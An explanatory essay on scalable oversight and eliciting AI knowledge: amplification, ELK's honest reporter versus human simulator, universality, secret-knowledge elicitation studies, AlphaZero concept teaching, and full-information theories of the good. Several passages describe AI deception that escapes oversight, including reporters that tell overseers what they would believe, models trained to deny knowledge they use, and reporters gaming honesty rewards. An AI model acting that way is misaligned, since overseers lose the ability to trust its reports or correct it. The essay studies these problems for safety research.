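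One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts what the AI knows into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person watching the video would believe. People can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. On these scenes the two reporters give the same answers, so training penalises them equally. Their answers differ only when a theft is too sophisticated for a person to notice, which is when people most need the truth. If the human labels contain mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

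The argument shows that people can't settle whether training produces the honest or the dishonest reporter by giving more feedback of the same kind, because both reporters fit the data. This doesn't mean that training will produce the dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which one training would find.

The anchor to human intent fails here. In the four-line clause example, an AI that reports its real assessment and an AI that reports whatever lawyers will find most believable would earn the same reward on every clause that lawyers can judge. A hundred more lawyers could judge more clauses, but both AIs would do equally well on those too. If the AI departs from what the clients want only on clauses that no lawyer can judge, the lawyers can't identify or correct the departure.

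### What amplification still fixes

Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own. Eventually, a model would have important knowledge that amplification never produces, and distillation can't pass on knowledge the amplified process lacks.

In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a system that must choose the action that will put people in the best long-term position. The answer may depend on which technologies will be valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating the people involved. A model may have learned to judge such things through trial and error, by keeping whatever internal features gave good predictions. People who split the question among themselves would be thinking about it without that trial and error.

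Christiano still thought amplification solved some of the most obvious problems. An AI may think faster than its overseers, be much larger, have more experience or use better algorithms, and amplification can reduce all these differences. He considered it by far the best concrete strategy available for aligning more powerful systems, though he saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different. He also believed no other approach had made theoretical progress on inaccessible information, so abandoning amplification would not avoid the problem.

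Debate has developed a lot since 2020, but its theorems don't remove this obstacle, because they still rely on a person to judge the last small step.

Christiano and colleagues asked what would happen if these methods worked perfectly. They imagined AI assistants that honestly help people do science, including by proposing theories, running experiments and explaining the results. This would give people more than extra time to think, because the assistants can gather new evidence. People could then label scenes in the vault that they would not otherwise have understood.

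Even so, people might not catch up with the AI. Training a network by gradient descent, which adjusts its internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, may produce knowledge with fewer resources than doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would cost significantly more to train. Biologists might then have excellent predictions but understand nothing about them except that they were accurate.

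With enough time and experiments, science might uncover everything the network knows, so the obstacle in this case is again partly cost. If a predictor cost $100 million to train and an equally knowledgeable explainer cost $10 billion, few companies would pay for the explainer.

Researchers have tried to change the training to favour the honest reporter, but dishonest reporters can often adapt. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose between believable stories.

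### Judging the design instead of the answers

The argument about M* and BAD assumes that trainers see only a model's inputs and outputs. *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* accepts the argument under that assumption and treats it as a reason to stop building AI this way. In most machine learning, developers write down a way to score candidates and have a computer search for one that scores well. People don't make aeroplanes, microwaves or chopsticks like this. A chopstick factory doesn't have one department that makes sticks of all shapes and sizes and another that only scores them.

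Engineers design an aeroplane from parts whose purposes they understand, so they can judge it by examining how the parts work together as well as by flying it. If people could build an AI this way, they might be able to see that it reports honestly without inferring this from its answers. The reply therefore recommends putting more effort into design and looking inside models to understand how they work.

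Christiano agreed that design had succeeded in other fields but answered that search was badly outperforming it in AI, and that there was no record of competitive designs for people to imitate. He hoped that AIs might become good designers, which could close the gap, but he preferred to prepare for the case in which search continued to outperform design. Search has done so thus far. Today's most capable models all come from large-scale training, and their developers did not choose the individual numbers inside them.

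Design might also solve less of the problem than it seems to. Suppose engineers understood every part of an AI when they first switched it on, and it then read a book. What it learned would come from its own search for good explanations, and the engineers would not automatically understand it. The person who wrote the reply agreed that any good design would probably use search this way. Another participant, who worked on an AI architecture with a hand-written, human-readable learning algorithm, reported that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem there. A lawyer could understand exactly how the contract AI learns and still not know what it had learned from a million contracts.

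The reply identifies a real gap in the argument. The human simulator and the direct translator earn the same reward, but only the simulator has to work out what a person would believe. Someone who could see that difference inside the models would have evidence that no amount of grading provides.

### Questions with no true answer

Some information may seem inaccessible because there is no fact to discover. One reader of Christiano's essay distinguished what takes a lot of work to find out from what has no unique answer. If nobody can tell what Alice is thinking, perhaps she doesn't have one definite thought that an AI could report. "She is annoyed" and "she is tired" may both be reasonable descriptions of the same state of mind. On this view, people should want an AI to describe Alice in a relevant and helpful way, and shouldn't imagine it is hiding the one correct description.

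This is a good objection to the example of Alice's thoughts, but it doesn't apply to the diamond, which is either in the room or not. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions like this, where an answer could be clearly wrong, and set aside borderline cases. They don't require an AI to say whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after people have gradually replaced all its parts. But if someone secretly swapped a chair for an identical one a minute ago, the AI would be clearly wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

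Another of their examples concerns people who believe that "miasma", or bad air, causes flu. An AI that knows about viruses cannot perfectly answer whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. If someone had poisoned the guests, though, the AI should not blame miasma. Even when a question relies on a mistaken theory, some answers can be more misleading than others.

The AI may also know of a cause for which people have no concept. *Introduction to inaccessible information* imagines that Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, microscopic machines that nobody has heard of. An AI that reported what a person would conclude from her symptoms would say only that she is ill. It might do better to report that her illness has a cause with no human name, which would mislead an ordinary diagnosis and might be a sign of a wider catastrophe. People could act on that warning without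 understanding the machines. One reader found such examples slightly unfair, because in the truly inaccessible cases nobody could even name what is missing.

The same division applies to the four-line clause. There may be no single answer to whether the clause is "dangerous", because that depends on how much the clients mind a lawsuit. But there is an answer to whether it will lead to a lawsuit within ten years, and to whether the AI would have given the same warning if one phrase had been different. The objection removes some questions from the problem but leaves many that matter to the clients.

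### Doing without such knowledge

Developers could refuse to use any AI verdict that people can't check. But Christiano fears that people who rely only on what they can check would lose to AIs that use everything they know. His essay compares them to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on some easily measured quantity. Its managers would sacrifice everything they didn't measure. The code would become impossible to maintain, customers' goodwill would disappear, research would stop, and the company would get into trouble with regulators. It would therefore lose to its competitors.

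This would be dangerous, and not just a disadvantage, only if some AI used inaccessible information to pursue a long-term goal that conflicts with human interests. Christiano thinks this could happen because almost any long-term goal would be enough. For example, a model trained to maximize its reward over the next 50 minutes might generalize to maximizing it over the next 50 years. People, by contrast, specifically need to know whether a plan is really good for them. Otherwise, they might have a good plan and not recognize it.

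Another respondent to the essay doubts that any method could completely remove this disadvantage. An AI that pursues a simple goal of its own can use all its knowledge directly. Amplification and debate go through an intermediate question, such as what a person would conclude after long thought or what would convince a judge. Even if that question is a perfectly safe substitute for what people want, using it leaves some of the AI's knowledge unused. The respondent thinks a tradeoff between safety and performance is probably inevitable, so any way of unlocking the remaining knowledge would either reduce performance in some other way or create a new way for the system to go wrong.

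Neither side has proved its case. An honest reporter that required almost no extra resources would refute the pessimistic view, but nobody has shown how to train one reliably. The pessimistic reply includes no estimate of how large the loss must be. Developers might accept a small loss. If the loss were large, the reply's author would place more hope in building defences during a limited period when people had safe superhuman AIs and nobody had yet deployed a dangerous one of comparable power.

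## Ways to bring an AI's knowledge within human reach

If people could acquire an AI's unexplained knowledge with a finite amount of work, developers would not have to choose between using that knowledge unexplained and doing without it. A verdict that people can't reproduce today would then be merely impractical to reproduce, and amplification or debate might reduce the work required. For the four-line clause, a large team of lawyers with access to the AI and its training data would need a procedure that taught them everything the AI knows about the clause. Christiano calls a process that can always do this "universal".

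### What it means to know everything an AI knows

Christiano's main essay on the idea, *Towards formalizing universality*, compares a system A that answers questions, such as HCH, with a computation C, such as a trained neural network. Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take it over. If A is universal, it knows about any such flaw that would work, so C can't use the flaw to trick A.

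To find out what A believes, people ask it. C may be unable to answer questions, or may answer dishonestly, so Christiano allows any "reasonable" way of inferring its beliefs from its behavior. One observer might assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it expects a certain exchange to go badly. Another might assume it is trying to play like a human, and infer different beliefs. A has to match both sets of beliefs, so nobody needs to decide which ones C really has. A method isn't reasonable if it supplies the knowledge it attributes to C. For example, it shouldn't credit a program that answers "yes" to everything with knowing that a difficult theorem is true. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition.

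Matching C can't mean being more accurate on every question, because true information sometimes makes an estimate worse. A forecaster who sees dark clouds may raise the chance of rain from 30% to 70%, and if the day stays dry, a forecaster who never looked outside will have been closer. Christiano therefore asks whose estimates an observer would trust. A set of estimates 𝔼¹ "dominates" another set 𝔼², from the point of view of an observer with estimates 𝔼, if:

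𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here X is any quantity with a limited range, such as 1 if the clause leads to a lawsuit and 0 if it doesn't. Φ is any simple piece of information about the two sets of estimates, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the observer's own estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is the estimate the observer then expects from 𝔼¹. If the two sides are equal for every X and Φ, the observer always defers to 𝔼¹.

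Suppose a lawyer learns that HCH estimates a 20% chance of a lawsuit and the contract AI estimates 90%. If HCH dominates the AI from the lawyer's point of view, the lawyer's estimate should also be 20%. That makes sense only if HCH has taken into account whatever led the AI to 90%.

HCH would be universal if its answers dominated every set of beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to any computation of a given complexity. More complex computations would require a larger HCH, and Christiano hopes the increase would be modest. A version called max-HCH searches for the answer a person would rate most highly. For some fixed k, max-HCH with a budget of k × n should dominate a computation that uses max-HCH with a budget of n. If so, feedback that humans cannot reproduce because they lack the knowledge would become feedback they could reproduce with a large enough budget, and the factor k would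 add to the budget required.

Christiano doesn't think plain HCH meets this standard in practice. To match a trained network, the people in HCH would also need tools for examining its internal activity and access to its training data, and he expects even this would require further ideas.

The definition also depends heavily on the observer. To meet it, A must know even a random number that the observer has just thought of, as one reader pointed out. Christiano considers this a defect and hopes for a better definition. Until then, a proof of universality would show only that a particular observer has reason to trust A. In his example, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

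### From poker rules to alien reasoning

People in HCH can't dismiss an AI's methods just for being hard to understand. If developers searched through many programs and kept the one that best predicted past cases, that program's record is a good reason to expect it to predict new cases well. Christiano considers three kinds of program that such a search might find and asks whether people in HCH could come to share the programs' beliefs.

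The easiest to match is a program that reasons by deduction. It might predict how poker players behave using the rules of the game and a principle such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". People in HCH can apply the same principle to the training data and see how well it explains what happened. Suppose they initially give it a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. In 20 past hands, it predicted with 90% confidence whether Bob was bluffing, and it was right every time, while a coin toss would have had a 50% chance each time. By Bayes' theorem, this multiplies the odds in its favour by:

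(0.9 / 0.5)^20 ≈ 127,000

The principle is now about 93% likely to be true, and people can use it to follow the program's reasoning about the next hand.

This would solve the problem of the hundred lawyers who share a million contracts and don't know which phrase to count. If the AI's intuition turned out to be a rule about a certain phrase, the lawyers would know to count it, and each could do so in 10,000 contracts. They would then understand the verdict, and the remaining obstacle would be the labor of counting.

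A program that makes predictions by simulating the world is harder to match. People can confirm from its track record that the simulation is accurate, but they may not be able to interpret it. Christiano imagines a program that tracks every atom in a room containing a person named Alice. One could reasonably say that the program has detailed beliefs about Alice, though nothing in it is labeled "Alice". People would have to find a "bridging hypothesis" that connects patterns of atoms to familiar things, and test whether it explains other facts they know. Christiano hopes that finding this hypothesis wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that predicts familiar events must already contain part of the connection.

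His last example uses "alien reasoning", a method that works but is unlike anything people do. To forecast whether the stock market will rise, the program fills in a large table of numbers. Each row, and the column with the same number, stands for a possible fact. Row 1 might stand for "interest rates will rise" and row 2 for "oil prices will fall". The number where row 1 meets column 2 acts as the probability that both are true, and the number where row 2 meets column 2 acts as the probability that oil prices will fall. If the news has already confirmed that interest rates will rise, these two numbers must be equal. The program considers every table that satisfies a long list of such constraints and chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then reads its forecast from the top left corner of that table.

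People can easily learn from the record that the forecasts are good. To match all of the program's beliefs, they must also work out what the other rows stand for and whether to trust them. Christiano suggests they might find a set of labels that makes sense of the constraints. They could then compare two explanations. One is that tables with large determinants just happen to give good forecasts. The other is that the world tends to resemble such tables, which would explain both the constraints and the successful forecasts. A careful reasoner might prefer the second because it explains more with a single assumption.

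Christiano calls this discussion speculative, and it is the weakest part of the case for universality. An argument for why the method works might be much longer than the method or much harder to find, and some successful methods may have no such argument. Even after labelling every row, people would then know the program's beliefs about oil prices but not why those beliefs tended to be true, so they would still be relying on its track record.

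The labels could also be wrong. People can test them only against facts they already know, and two sets of labels might fit all those facts but differ on everything else. This is the same difficulty as choosing between the honest reporter and the one that says what people would believe.

Christiano worried less about an AI that reasons its way to a new method, because the AI would have grounds for expecting the method to work, and a team that knew everything the AI knew would know them too.

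### Training the model to report

Universality describes the goal but not how to train for it. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the source of the diamond example, aims to find a way to train an honest reporter, so that people don't have to rediscover what the model has learned. Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter.

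In one round, the builder has a person operate the diamond vault and try to fool other people who are watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and can label the scene correctly, so training now penalizes a reporter that only reports what the observers would believe. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter answers every training question as well as the honest one, but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

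In another strategy, the builder rewards reporters for answering early in the AI's chain of calculation. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while a dishonest one has to wait until the AI has worked out what the camera will show. The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, a dishonest reporter can predict what people will believe before the AI has worked out whether the robber will go ahead, so it can answer before an honest one.

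Recent theory supports the breaker. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that reliably scores well will imitate the evaluator instead of being honest. A second theorem shows that training may still produce an imitator even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. This theorem applies to training that doesn't favour any one of the AIs that score equally well, so it doesn't rule out a method that favours honesty based on something other than the score, such as what researchers find inside the model.

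In experiments, models often contain answers they don't give. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose (2024) in which simple probes recovered correct answers from the internal activity of "quirky" language models even when the models' outputs were wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that located such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was incorrect or evasive.

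In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques used only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, and the continuation often revealed the secret.

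In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions in ordinary language about what is happening inside another copy of themselves. On model-auditing tests, these "oracles" matched or outperformed the best existing methods for examining networks.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the secrets or already knew the right answers, and people understand what a user's gender is. Nobody has the correct answers for clauses like the four-line one. Researchers have two main ways to work without them. They can train a model on easy questions and hope that it stays truthful on hard ones, or they can look, without using any labels, for a pattern in its activity that behaves as truth should. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the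 usual tests make both methods look better than they are. In those tests, truth is the most noticeable difference between statements, the training examples are balanced, and every question has an answer that the model can give.

Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these features, and no technique did reliably well on any of them. Combining techniques helped only partly. Real contracts seem likely to have all three problems. Most clauses are harmless, "dangerous" has no exact meaning, and it may be easier to detect whether a clause sounds alarming to a lawyer than whether it is dangerous.

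*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to act as if its evaluator were ideal. If the model learns how answers should change as evaluators improve, it might extend that pattern beyond the quality of any real evaluator. But no ideal evaluator exists to confirm that it has done so correctly.

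If eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) worked, people would understand the AI's report but not how the AI reached it. Someone who is told "The diamond is gone" can reject the plan that led to the theft. That is enough to tie the AI's judgment to human intent, even if people can't follow the AI's reasoning. But they would need evidence, beyond good scores, that the reporter is honest.

### Translating the model's concepts

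Even an honest report from an AI needs words that people understand. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that finding such words may be easier than expected. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, many human chess concepts corresponded closely to patterns in its internal activity.

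Some translations from an AI's concepts to human ones would be simple. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the AI tracks what is at every point in space. To translate, one finds the point that contains the diamond and checks which description fits. Christiano and colleagues worry more about an AI whose concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones.

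A more ambitious approach is to have people adopt the AI's way of thinking. In "imitative generalization", a computer searches for the change to people's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions. That change might remove the idea of a diamond altogether, in which case people would predict the camera's images very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

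Christiano and colleagues are still hopeful. They compare the situation to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our own universe. Discovering the code by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. With the code in hand, it might take only a few years to work out which parts correspond to tables and people, and the right answer might be obvious once found. They want to describe how a team with enough time would recognize the correct translation, then use that description to train a reporter, so that nobody would have to spend those years during training. This would make the knowledge impractical instead of impossible to obtain, but they hadn't found a description that works for every model.

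Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start at the human end. They assume that people judge an AI's behaviour by adding up the features they care about, and that people sometimes misjudge which features are present. This gives two sums:

true value = Σ (actual amount of each feature) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (amount the person believes is present) × (how much the person values it)

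If developers know what a person believed when giving feedback, they can work backwards from the feedback to the person's values. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a reviewer gives working code 2 points and would take off 5 for a security hole. One program works but has a hole that the reviewer misses, so the reviewer gives it 2 points, though its true value is −3. But if the reviewer never notices a hole in any program, the feedback is the same whether the reviewer hates security holes or loves them. An AI that learned from this feedback might start adding holes.

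Now suppose the reviewer also sees a second program, notices its hole and gives it −3. Developers learn from the first score that the reviewer gives working code 2 points when they see no hole, and from the second that seeing a hole lowers the score by 5. They can then correct the first program's score to −3, even though the reviewer still thinks that program is safe.

Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of features that people believed they saw in some of the examples. So people need to notice a harmful feature in some examples, but not in every one where it occurs.

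This shows how people could keep control of the goal when they can't judge the facts. Lawyers recognize some dangerous clauses and object to them. If an AI correctly detects the same danger in the four-line clause, developers can apply the lawyers' objection there too. But if the AI has found a kind of danger that no lawyer has recognized in any contract, the lawyers' feedback doesn't show how much the clients would mind.

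The hard part is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré propose using a very capable model's internal activity to represent what is really there, and its activity when told to think like a typical human evaluator to represent what a person would believe. They cite evidence that researchers can convert a model's activity into human concepts by a linear translation, which uses only weighted sums. They call imitating human beliefs the most speculative part of the plan, because a model may answer as a person would while still representing the truth internally. An earlier, weaker version of the model might share more of people's blind spots. The work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to others.

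The model would also have to be extremely capable. Lang and Forré's example was a model that could tell whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, an ability that seemed much further off in 2025 than it does now.

Under this plan, people would trust the AI about the facts and trust the developers to have inferred their values correctly. With four named features, a reviewer could look at the number assigned to security holes and object if it were positive. In the practical version, the numbers would be assigned to thousands of unnamed signals inside a network, and nobody could check them that way. The mathematics works as long as a translation of those signals into human terms exists, even if nobody writes it down. But for people to check the numbers, developers would probably have to write it down, at least for the features that matter most.

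### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People would depend less on reports and translations if they could learn the AI's concepts themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* with four top chess players, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

To find concepts, the researchers compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with worse plans that it had considered and rejected. They recorded its internal activity at each step of both plans and looked for a short list of weights, v, that would score the chosen plan at least as high throughout:

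minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is AlphaZero's activity at step t of the chosen plan, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes most of the weights zero. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece. Each v represents one possible concept, though nobody knows yet what it means.

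The researchers then kept only concepts that they could teach and that seemed new. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it improved on other positions with the same concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

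Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
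| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and described the idea as useful but "not natural".

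The study is good evidence that people can learn something from an AI that had no human teacher, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. It had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have just encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though players at this level already do so routinely. The new puzzles may also have been easier. And since the researchers selected concepts that another AI could learn, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

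It is also unclear whether the grandmasters understood the concepts or only learned to recognize them. The researchers never named or described any concept for them, and themselves found it hard to say what the examples of one concept had in common. But the grandmasters could follow individual solutions by playing through the moves and seeing what happened to Black's king. That is enough to reproduce a verdict about one position, even if they grasp the general idea only intuitively.

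Such an intuition is also safer in a person than in an AI that nobody can question. A lawyer who had learned to sense the danger in the four-line clause would know what the clients wanted and could judge whether the danger mattered to them. The clients would have to take the lawyer's word, but they already rely on experts this way.

Teaching could also be quick. A lawyer could read a dozen well-chosen contracts in two hours, instead of spending 83 years on a million. The grandmasters had limited time, and Schut and colleagues suggest that they might have learned more from longer study or from trying their own moves against AlphaZero.

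If the AI were wrong, lawyers who learned from its verdicts would learn its mistakes. Chess players can test a plan by playing the position out, but lawyers would need examples with known outcomes, such as old contracts that did or didn't end up in court. The AI would choose which ones they study.

Lawyers with this training could also help elicit the AI's knowledge by labelling clauses that other lawyers misjudge. A reporter that imitated ordinary lawyers would get those clauses wrong and lose reward. But as in the game with the vault, a reporter could learn to imitate the trained lawyers instead, and would still give false answers about any clause they misjudged.

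## Whether idealized human judgment still expresses human intent

The clients might sign a contract containing the four-line clause today but refuse if they knew what the AI knows or had a year to think about it. Most proposals for tying AI feedback to human intent depend on a similar claim about what people would decide under better conditions. But only an improved version of the clients would refuse, and that version might also want different things than the actual clients do.

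### Two ways to improve on a decision

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and were more like the people we want to be.

To explain "knew more", Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, and Fred would have asked for that box if he had known. To explain "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simpler way, using three ropes and a teddy bear.

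The person's goal stays the same in both examples. The extra week only lets them make better use of what they already know, so it is easy to accept the new plan as their own. Learning one fact about a box is just as harmless. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. He might write any of several different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize the person he would become.

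Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a conclusion to the actual person. The distance is short if they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, medium if they would first need a lot of education and argument, and long if they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Extra thinking can also lead far from the original person, because Yudkowsky's "thought faster" includes thinking with a more powerful brain.

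Yudkowsky would trust distant selves more when they object to something than when they recommend it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. By the same rule, the clients could reasonably drop the four-line clause because of an unexplained warning, if they lost little by doing so. They would need much better evidence to sign a strange clause on an AI's prediction that wiser versions of them would be glad they did.

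HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, adds only deliberation. A million copies of Fred could discuss the two boxes for an hour each, and unless one of them looked inside, they would still have a 50% chance of choosing the diamond. But no copy would have gone through the years of education that might make Fred unrecognizable to himself.

HCH specifies a procedure, so its defenders have to show that its answers match what the person would conclude after long thought. Extrapolated volition, by contrast, is defined as what people would want under better conditions, but Yudkowsky had no procedure for calculating it.

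### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. According to "full-information accounts", something is good for you if you would want it after fully understanding it and the alternatives. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by the forum user crazy88 and a co-author, traces this idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

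Such accounts explain why people don't always benefit from getting what they want. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would make her unhappy. These accounts also explain how people can benefit from things they don't want, as when someone who has no desire for pineapple tries it for the first time and loves it.

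The simplest version has the odd result that looking up a film's start time isn't good for someone who wants to see it, because their fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what your informed self would want you to want in your actual situation. DeepMind's target for oversight similarly describes someone who understands all the AI's reasons and judges its output for people who don't.

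If a person's desires determine what is good for them, one might ask why anyone should correct those desires. Sobel discusses a comparison to a watch by the philosopher David Enoch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to improve the watch.

Sobel replies that the information corrects the person's understanding of the options. If they misunderstand an option, they don't really want it as it is. Similarly, someone comparing ice creams might cleanse their palate between flavors to taste each one accurately, without having decided in advance which they should prefer. By this standard, showing the clients what a lawsuit would involve is a legitimate correction, but training them to mind lawsuits less is not.

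An AI may find it hard to make only the first kind of change. In a comment on the article by crazy88 and a co-author, Yudkowsky imagines someone about to drink a glass of bleach that they believe is water. An AI with a model of how this person makes decisions could correct the belief, rerun the model and predict that they would rather have water. This works if the model keeps beliefs separate from values, as Lang and Forré's method for correcting a reviewer's scores does. But Yudkowsky expects any accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. In such a model, changing what a person believes might also change what they care about.

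### One adviser and many possible lives

The informed adviser may be impossible even in theory. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life. Each option would turn the person into someone with different loves, hates, pains and pleasures, so it is unclear whose feelings should settle the choice.

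Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains why choosing between lives differs from choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing whether to develop certain feelings or suppress them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable personality left on which to base a preference.

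Sobel had made a similar argument in 1994, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. In one of his examples, an adviser who had already experienced many versions of a first kiss could not experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would work, and crazy88 and a co-author summarize his reasons. Remembering a life alongside many others may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser used to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Since people's outlooks change over time, each person would also have many possible advisers, who might disagree.

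The article itself suggests a kind of parliament, in which a computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No single mind would need to hold every experience, though members might still think the actual person better off dead. No member could compare its own life with all the others, just as none of the hundred lawyers who divided up a million contracts could see the whole pattern. According to the article, this is acceptable because the parliament only has to reveal a person's values accurately enough to be useful, not define what is valuable in every possible case.

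A simpler reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, not if the adviser knows as much as the person can. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) gives up "ideal" preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, but defends "informed" ones, which people can form from accurate information and careful thought. The amount of information needed may depend on the person and the choice. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being, despite his own objections.

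This more modest standard seems sufficient for much of the work AIs do. To judge the four-line clause, the clients need to know how likely a lawsuit is, what it would cost and how long it might last. They don't have to experience every life they could lead. The objection is more serious for an AI that advises a young person on whether to become a monk, because the advice would influence who that person becomes.

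### Why anyone should listen to their informed self

Rosati also argues that even if a fully informed adviser could exist, the actual person might not care what it wanted. In Norlin's illustration, a blunt person upsets friends by pointing out their faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but a blunt person who has no empathy may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

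Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes a man who would become a music fan if he knew more about music. That doesn't make attending a festival good for him now if he doesn't enjoy music. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general worry from Sobel, that how people value things depends partly on the limitations that a full-information account removes.

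This worry applies more to the four-line clause than to the long contract. A lawyer who spends months on the long contract can show the clients the definition that cancels their right to leave. A lawyer who somehow absorbed the results of a million contracts might have a different attitude to risk afterward, and perhaps regard a lawsuit as an ordinary business expense. The clients could accept this lawyer's forecast and still have good reason to reject the lawyer's judgment about whether to sign.

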